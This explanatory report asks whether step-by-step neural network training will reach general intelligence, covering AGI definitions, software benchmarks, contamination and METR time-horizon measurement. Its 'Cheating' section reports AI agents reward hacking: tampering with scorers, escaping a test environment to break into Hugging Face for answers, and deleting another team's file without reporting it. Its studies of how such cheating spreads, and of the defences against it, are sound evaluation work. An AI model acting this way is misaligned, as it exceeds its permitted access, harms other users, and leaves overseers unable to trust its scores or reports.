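# Will step-by-step neural network progress on harder tasks reach general intelligence or stall?

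## The question, and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly every kind of work people do with their minds and, on some definitions, with their hands. The largest AI companies are openly trying to build one. Much of their effort goes into repeating a cycle in which they train a neural network, test it, study its errors, and train again with more data or computation. When the tests become easy, they move to harder ones. They apply this cycle to software tasks and, increasingly, to robots. It is an open question whether this will lead to general intelligence, how long it would take, and whether the gains might run out first.

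Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND, concluded that much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from people defining it differently. The rest of the disagreement is real, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

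### How developers build and improve a model

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a "weight" (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes a number on. In a network for recognising pictures, the early layers come to respond to edges and simple shapes, and later layers combine these into something like a face. The network learns these features in training rather than having them written in by hand. It produces an output, and an algorithm works out how far off the output was and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

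The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, divides the training of a leading model into two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, typically training it to predict the next piece. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and accounts for much of a model's compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run it. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information about the world but carries out requests poorly.

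Post-training makes a model useful, and the most relevant part of it here is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Suppose a model makes fifty attempts to fix a fault in a program, and four pass the program's automatic tests. Training then makes the steps in those four more probable next time. Code that must pass tests is a checkable task, because a computer can score the result quickly and without help. Choosing a research direction is a judgement task, which has no clear or fast signal of success, so the algorithm has much less to work with. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists, among the developments that could bring AGI before 2030, a usable reward signal for work that is hard to check, or skill that carries over to such work from easily checked tasks.

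Developers also surround the model with software that lets it use tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a robot arm. The resulting agent works in steps, reading the outcome of each before taking the next, until the task ends. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how the following years might go, contrasts the systems of 2024, which could turn bullet points into an email, with coding agents it describes for 2025, which would take an instruction over a workplace chat and change the code on their own.

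While developing a model, developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. If the model strays from its goal during long tasks, they build more long tasks and train on those. Over years, the tests also have to be replaced with harder ones. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, saturates when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

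Developers have also changed what they add in each cycle. According to the Government Office for Science, the gains until mid-2024 came from putting more data and compute into pretraining. Since then, the largest gains have come from post-training, including training models to work through a problem at length before they answer. Anyone who expects this progress to continue is therefore assuming, in part, that developers will keep finding new things to scale.

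### Whether the cycle could be enough

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave the name "prosaic AGI" to general intelligence reached through step-by-step progress. Such a system would replicate human behaviour without anyone having learned anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Developers would build it with known kinds of method, far more computing power and a lot of adjustment. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, because over some thirty years learning algorithms with plenty of computation had done surprisingly well against approaches that first required an understanding of thought. Christiano wanted safety researchers to prepare for prosaic AGI, and a one-in-ten chance is ample reason to do so, though it gives little reason to expect that prosaic AGI will happen.

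In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) made a bolder argument from history. He wrote that over seventy years, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and general methods that used more computation eventually did better. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's view, search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

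The record is impressive, but all of these tasks are easy to score, since a player wins or loses a game of Go and a transcript is right or wrong. Sutton gives no example of a machine choosing a research programme or running a firm. The lesson is also only about how methods compare, and a general method could beat every hand-built rival without matching the range of things a person can do. It is unclear, too, whether today's models are what Sutton had in mind. He ends the essay by asking for agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered, and pretraining on human writing puts many of those existing discoveries into a model.

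The opposing claim is that present networks lack something that more of the same training will not supply, such as the ability to keep learning after release or to learn from few examples. On that view, scores will rise for a while, and then progress will stall until someone has a new idea.

### Four standards for general intelligence

**Expert-level mental work.** The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, gives the most exact version of this standard in its 2025 forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model*. It defines "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a test, the group imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system passes if it could then fully automate 95% of US remote-work jobs, though not necessarily all at once.

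Other definitions set the bar lower. OpenAI's charter uses most economically valuable work as its standard, without specifying what "most" covers, and some expert surveys use the ability to do most professions as well as a typical human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its reference. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, weights each at 10%, and adapts tests made for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

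Extrapolating from the total score could be misleading, because three of the ten abilities did not improve between the two models: speed, retrieving stored knowledge, and storing new long-term memories. Both models scored zero on the last of these. A system could reach 90% and still be unable to remember the next day what it had learned. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore count only 100% as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that their definition does not specify whether prompted performance is enough, or whether a system must also act without a person setting up each task.

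**Physical work as well.** Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its actuators and sensors. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reports that Morris and colleagues take a similar position, in which physical ability adds to a system's generality but is not a condition of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition confined to "cognitive tasks" is not really general if it leaves out something like locomotion. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but in practice it is easier to keep two standards, one that includes physical work and one that doesn't, since a system might do every remote job in the country and be no use on a building site.

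Small changes in wording can greatly affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047, and for the full automation of every occupation it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the second question requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents were reacting to the phrasing.

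**Learning as efficiently as people.** The same 2026 paper on specialisation argues that a definition based on learning or adaptation provides its own measure, which is how fast a system adapts to a new task. One could test this by comparing how much practice a model and a person each need to do an unfamiliar job well. Such a test is appealing because developers cannot prepare a model for it simply by training it on more of the expected questions. However, it is hard to find a task that is truly new to a network whose training data covers much of the public internet.

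The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term AGI and tracks a series of narrower events, most of them inside AI companies. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher by a choice between a staff of AI researchers alone and a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Unlike test scores, these definitions are directly about usefulness. But no company will ever face either choice, so outsiders have to infer the answer from what the company says about its own work.

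Whether Anthropic's model Claude counts as AGI depends heavily on the standard used. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, the company's president, that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, given that Claude codes about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. Claude passes by that standard. But in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues still placed the Superhuman AI Researcher in the future for every company, including Anthropic. A language model in a data centre also fails the physical standard until someone connects it to a robot that can do the job.

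Of the four, expert-level mental work is the best endpoint for the cycle as a whole, because it requires more than coding ability and refers to jobs that outsiders can observe. Physical work needs to be judged separately.

### Fast progress, slow progress and a plateau

Once general intelligence is defined, an observer can check which outcome has occurred. Progress is fast if a system reaches expert level at nearly all mental work by the end of 2030. It is slow if frontier models, the most capable of their day, keep improving on fresh and harder tests but none reaches that level by then. A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gain to near zero before general intelligence is reached. Two years is a reasonable threshold for "lasting", because the Government Office for Science puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI can complete at about seven months, so two flat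 years would mean three missed doublings. A plateau counts only if developers are still trying to make progress, since a deliberate halt to training by governments or companies would not be evidence about the method.

The year 2030 is a convention, but a common one. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, set out four scenarios for that date, from stalled to accelerated progress. The Government Office for Science describes three trajectories, without estimating how likely each is, and gives markers for them:

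| By 2030 | Slowed | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work, such as software | Tasks that take an experienced person days | Tasks that take a month or longer | Tasks of any length |
| Open-ended work | Skilled people stay ahead in strategy, negotiation and new ideas | AI matches an average person at most mental tasks; people set the direction | AI beats experts at virtually all mental tasks |
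| Learning after release | Basic | From stored records and fairly regular retraining | Continuous |
| Robots | Repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories | Some tasks in variable settings, mostly in industry | Complex tasks in changing settings, across many industries |
| AI research | AI speeds it up | AI does a large share, with diminishing returns | AI automates it, and progress feeds on itself |

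Only the take-off column meets this report's threshold for general intelligence. The middle column counts as slow, although someone who defines AGI by the typical worker could say it had arrived in that world. Even the left-hand column assumes systems well ahead of those of 2026, so it doesn't describe a plateau. Its software marker of "days" is also close to being out of date. The same document cites a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that AI completed 12-hour software tasks about half the time in February 2026. The rows on open-ended work and robots will probably distinguish the trajectories better.

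People also use "plateau" for three different events. Test scores can flatten because models have reached a benchmark's top mark, even though their ability may still be rising. If new models get different scores on a harder test, ability hasn't stalled. Scores can also climb while ability stands still, because test questions have leaked into the training data, a problem Sarma and colleagues report across widely used benchmarks. A plateau in ability shows up only when successive models, each trained more than the last, get the same scores on uncontaminated tests that still leave plenty of room to improve.

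Economic effects can arrive long after the technology that causes them. In American manufacturing, productivity gains lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but reorganising a firm around a chatbot is a much bigger change than using one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right. The lag can also hide a stall, because companies would keep finding uses for existing models for years after the models stopped improving. Revenue and employment figures over a year or two are therefore poor evidence about whether the cycle of training and testing is still producing more capable systems.

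## Setting harder software tests as models pass the old ones

Tests give more direct evidence than revenue of whether new models are still improving, and some of the most developed tests are for software. In 2021 a model being tested typically had to write one short function. By late 2026 an agent might spend hours on a large project, and the best models still scored only about half the available points on the hardest benchmarks.

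### What a software benchmark consists of

A team building a benchmark can write tasks from scratch or take them from the public history of real projects, where people have already described a problem and fixed it. The team also needs tests, which are short programs that run the finished code and check what it does. The model usually doesn't see the tests. The team also sets rules, such as which tools the model may use, how long it has, whether it can go online and how many attempts it gets.

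The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer, and the research group Epoch AI says the scores on its leaderboard are generally averages over several runs. Each leaderboard entry names the agent software as well as the model, because the software can change the result.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets at each problem. HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains 164 short Python problems. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of them with a single attempt at each, and 70.2% in at least one of 100 attempts.

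Newer tests take more software to run. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes each task as a container, a sealed-off software environment that holds a whole project. An agent may use its tools tens or hundreds of times, and grading can require a second container and another language model as judge.

### One task from start to finish

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from an issue, a report of a fault or missing feature, that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a change to the code.

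The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

One of the issues concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. Python programmers can attach a "type hint" to a variable, for example to show that it should hold text, which Python calls a string. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints, gave a three-line program as an example, and asked for a diagram that labelled the variable as a string. An agent given this issue would find the code that draws the diagrams, change it to use the hints, and perhaps run the user's example to check the result.

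The agent's change could work perfectly and still fail the hidden tests. The developer who originally fixed the issue put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the tests load that function by name. If the agent gives its function a different name, the test file stops with an error before checking any diagrams, and the agent scores nothing.

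### From single functions to whole projects

HumanEval had saturated by mid-2024, when the best models solved about 92% of it. SWE-bench was harder because an agent had to navigate a large project and change code that other people had written. When SWE-bench launched, the best model solved about 2% of it.

Some of that difficulty was spurious. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It wanted to make the test fairer rather than harder. OpenAI's GPT-4o initially scored 33%. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting results and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

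SWE-bench Pro (2025) has longer tasks and draws on both public and private projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of this test too. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

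Terminal-Bench, a project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, covers a wider range of computer work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 led the first version in May 2025 with 43.2% (Merrill and Shaw, 2025). For version 2.0, released that November, the developers dropped easy tasks and ones that gave unreliable results, according to Snorkel AI. One such task was downloading a YouTube video, which was unreliable because the site kept changing its defences against bots. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, reports that every model scored under 65% on the 89 tasks.

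By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark's developers reported that the same model scored 33.8% on version 3.0, which has 74 harder and more varied tasks. This 50-point drop with no change in the model shows that a percentage means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were.

For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers removed 8 tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents a flat limit of eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% on this version, up from 34.4% on the previous one, and Fable 5 rose from 33.8% to 42.0%, so some of the apparent progress between versions came from changes in the test. In early September 2026, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra led version 4.0 with 57.7%, according to the software company Vellum. Its twenty-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version is better evidence of a real gain.

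Most of these benchmarks specify the work in detail. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a test in which agents have to infer more, for example, that a fault reported in one place also needs fixing in another. Claude Opus 5.5 led it with 45.5% in October 2026. Eight models that had scored between 44% and 55% on the previous version scored between 18% and 46% on this one. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what people consider good coding, but the wider spread makes it easier to tell the models apart.

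| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Best score at launch | Later best score | Time to saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | Write one function | 28.8% | About 92% (mid-2024) | About 3 years |
| SWE-bench (2023) | Resolve an issue in a real project | About 2% | Replaced by Verified | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (August 2024) | The same, with many faulty tasks removed | 33% | 80.9% (February 2026) | About 18 months |
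| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | Make longer changes, in more varied projects | 23.3% | 80.3% (by mid-2026) | About 8 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 (from November 2025) | Complete varied tasks at a command line | Under 65% | 83.8% (summer 2026) | Under a year |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0 (2026) | Complete longer tasks in more fields | 34.4% | 57.7% (September 2026) | Not saturated |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (October 2026) | Work from incomplete instructions | 45.5% | – | Not saturated |

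Benchmarks are saturating faster, which fits with accelerating progress but is weak evidence for it. Coding agents are now a major business, so developers probably start trying to raise their scores on a new test as soon as it appears. The final scores on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are also unreliable.

### Why software suits this cycle

A software project's public history contains most of what a tester needs: the original request, the code before and after the change, and often tests written by the people who made the change. SWE-bench Pro could therefore use a program to collect its tasks. An agent can also fail hundreds of times on copies of a project without breaking equipment or losing a customer. A full run of Terminal-Bench 3.0 takes about 370 attempts and can cost thousands of dollars, but nobody has to mark the answers by hand.

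Automatic tests can also be used to train a model, because they supply the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* makes this case for ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026. An agent gets a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has six hours to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 originals range from small utilities to FFmpeg, a large video tool. Many separate tests check each program, so a training algorithm can reward an agent for getting part of the behaviour right, whereas a single pass or fail for the whole program would give it nothing to reward until the first complete success.

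This probably accounts for much of the speed of progress in software. Developers can't create practice tasks as easily for work that requires judgement, which limits what we can infer about other work from progress in software.

### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and tuning

Open-source code is a convenient source of test questions, but models are also trained on it. OpenAI checked for leaks by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave the description and exact fix for one task from the task's identification number alone.

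A leak can help even without such complete recall. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django might have added this setting around version 4.1. An engineer who had never seen the later version would have had to guess that the setting was needed.

Faulty tasks lower scores instead. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. Anyone looking only at that score could have mistaken the slow rise for a plateau in ability, when the models had few fair tasks left to solve.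 Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a similar ceiling on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so it is very hard to score much above 93% honestly.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The Decoder reported that in one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. Other tests were so lenient that they accepted incomplete work. If the 30% estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Lenient tests, lucky guesses and leaked answers could all have contributed to those passes.

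Developers can also tune a system to a test by training the model on similar tasks or adjusting the software around it. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on this puzzle test with OpenAI's own agent software and 62.7% with a neutral version. The lower score is probably a better guide to performance on tasks for which nobody has adjusted the software.

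### Cheating

An agent that can search the web and edit files can also look up the answers or interfere with the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking. In an extreme case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

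Cheating can raise scores substantially. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on 23 security tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found lower rates of cheating in its own security tests, where five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases.

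The security company Gray Swan published figures for more ordinary tasks on 1 December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant runs five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

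| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from InternetUA. Rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so training agents on scored tasks doesn't seem to make frequent cheating unavoidable. But these rates can't be used to correct benchmark scores, because they include bad behaviour, such as deleting a colleague's file, that doesn't produce a false pass on a coding test.

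The rates also depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. A model with a low rate on Gray Swan's test might therefore cheat much more often in a team.

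### Remedies and their costs

Private tasks are less likely to leak. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, 2026) describes a test built on code that the company licensed from working businesses. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8% of the tasks. But there are only ten tasks, so each is worth ten percentage points, and outsiders cannot easily check private code for faults.

Writing and checking fair tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for FrontierCode 2.0, and each spent over 40 hours per task. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 suspect tasks in the audit of SWE-bench Pro. By then the best models had already passed 80%.

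Terminal-Bench's developers try to prevent cheating. They run a deliberately dishonest agent on each new task, and they grade results in a separate container, which blocks many kinds of tampering. Agents can still use the internet, as people doing the same work would, but the instructions tell them not to look for solutions to the task. The developers found this instruction surprisingly effective. Kouremetis had more mixed results. The strictest instructions reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it in four models.

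New or reworded tasks require running the models again, although developers can regrade old attempts if only the grading has changed. One leaderboard run of Terminal-Bench with Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Because each version has different tasks, its scores aren't directly comparable with the previous version's. To follow progress over several years, researchers need a scale that stays the same when the tasks change, such as how long each task takes a person.

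## Measuring software progress by the length of the task

Once researchers know how long each task takes a person, they can place old and new tasks on a single scale and compare models by the length of task they can complete. The best-known measurements of this kind are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the Berkeley non-profit updates as it tests new models. The page defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model is predicted to complete with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%.

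The two hours in a "two-hour horizon" describe the difficulty of the task, though people often take them to mean that the model can work alone for that long. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than a person, partly because they look fewer things up and often write the code in one go.

### Timing people and running models

METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two statisticians, counts 79 families of related tasks. The shortest tasks are comparable to looking up a fact, and longer ones include training a program to sort data into categories. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than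 a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two attempts succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five, so one slow attempt has less influence. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's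 figure instead.

The contractors have never seen the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's or a freelancer's than to those of someone who works on the code every day.

To test a model, METR sets it up as an agent, adjusts the agent software on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. Programs and people search the records for cheating, and several reviewers decide how to score the suspicious runs. All the runs could in theory finish in about a day, but METR says the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails and tasks need repair.

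### From passes and failures to a horizon

A model usually passes most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. METR draws a smooth curve through these results using a logistic formula, which can be written as:

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a task exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so p = σ(0) = 0.5. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t subtracts β from the number inside σ, so going from one hour to two changes that number as much as going from four hours to eight. This assumption needs separate justification.

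A computer searches for the h and β that best fit the observed passes and failures. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families, because ten variations on one problem provide less information than ten unrelated problems.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, has an estimated 50% horizon of 320 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that its β is 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, the number inside σ must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The model's 80% horizon would therefore be about 65 minutes, about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

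The result depends on β. If β were 1, the same 50% horizon would correspond to an 80% horizon of 122 minutes. METR originally fitted a separate β for each model. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single shared β predicted results outside the fitted data better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two must grow at the same rate. This fits METR's finding that the two trends are very similar.

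### Ord's constant failure rate

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler curve. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps, and an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of reaching the end then falls with length the way a radioactive sample decays, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 h, for every model. For Opus 4.5 that gives 103 minutes instead of 65. The two curves meet at the 50% horizon and separate on either side of it:

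| Length of task for a person | Success under the logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Success under a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours 40 minutes | 35% | 25% |
| 21 hours 20 minutes | 23% | 6% |

The difference matters most for long projects. If a company could check finished work cheaply, it might have an agent try a 21-hour task several times at a 23% chance of success per attempt, but probably not at 6%.

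Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 count against the simplest version of Ord's model, in which a task's length alone determines the chance of success. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its estimate of GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of them, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on every run, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Some two-hour tasks are evidently much harder for GPT-5 than others of the same length. When failure rates vary this much between tasks, the average success rate also falls more slowly at long lengths than it would with a single constant failure rate, which favours the logistic shape. Ord's account of accumulating mistakes could still be right within one kind of task.

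We can't learn much about very high reliability from either curve. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is under two minutes in the logistic example and nearly five by Ord's formula. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model couldn't reach 99%.

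### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling has the same height, steady percentage growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in a rising trend.

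METR published its first results in March 2025, reporting that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of that work, estimated this length at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and noted that the trend might have sped up.

In January 2026, METR revised its task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes 73 added tasks, 15 removed and 53 updated, often because instructions were confusing or a task was too easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before, and the doubling times changed:

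| Period | Task set | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | Revised, 228 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17-fold |

For the whole period since 2019, the revised figures also give 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Its newer testing software would have needed large changes to run those models.

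Much of the apparent speed-up between the two task sets comes from the change in measurement. The models were mostly the same, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It had also switched to new testing software, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the switch moved the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes and the one for o3 from 94 to 78, both within the error ranges.

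The starting date also affects the estimated doubling time. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost identical horizons on the revised tasks, at 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Only the line that starts in 2023 includes this flat stretch, which probably accounts for some of the gap between 131 and 89 days. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day estimate and none for the 89-day one, so the 131-day estimate is the safer measure of the recent rate. Even the upper end of that interval is over a month shorter than seven months.

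The early part of the line is also hard to compare with the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

### Errors in the human times

Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the revised set have times that METR measured with people, compared with 6 of the 14 in the original set. Measuring more was presumably too expensive, since several experts would each have to spend a day or more on a task that some of them would then fail. But the latest models' horizons depend on these long tasks.

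In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) treated each human time as uncertain instead of exact and recalculated everything. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. If the human times for every task were off in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2.3 to 12 hours.

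METR's estimates of task length also leave out failed human attempts. People who give up or run out of time have often found the task hard, so averaging only the successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves every point on the chart up or down together, so the slope of the line stays the same. The claim that horizons have been doubling every four or five months is therefore better supported than a claim about any one model's horizon, such as that it can do five-hour tasks.

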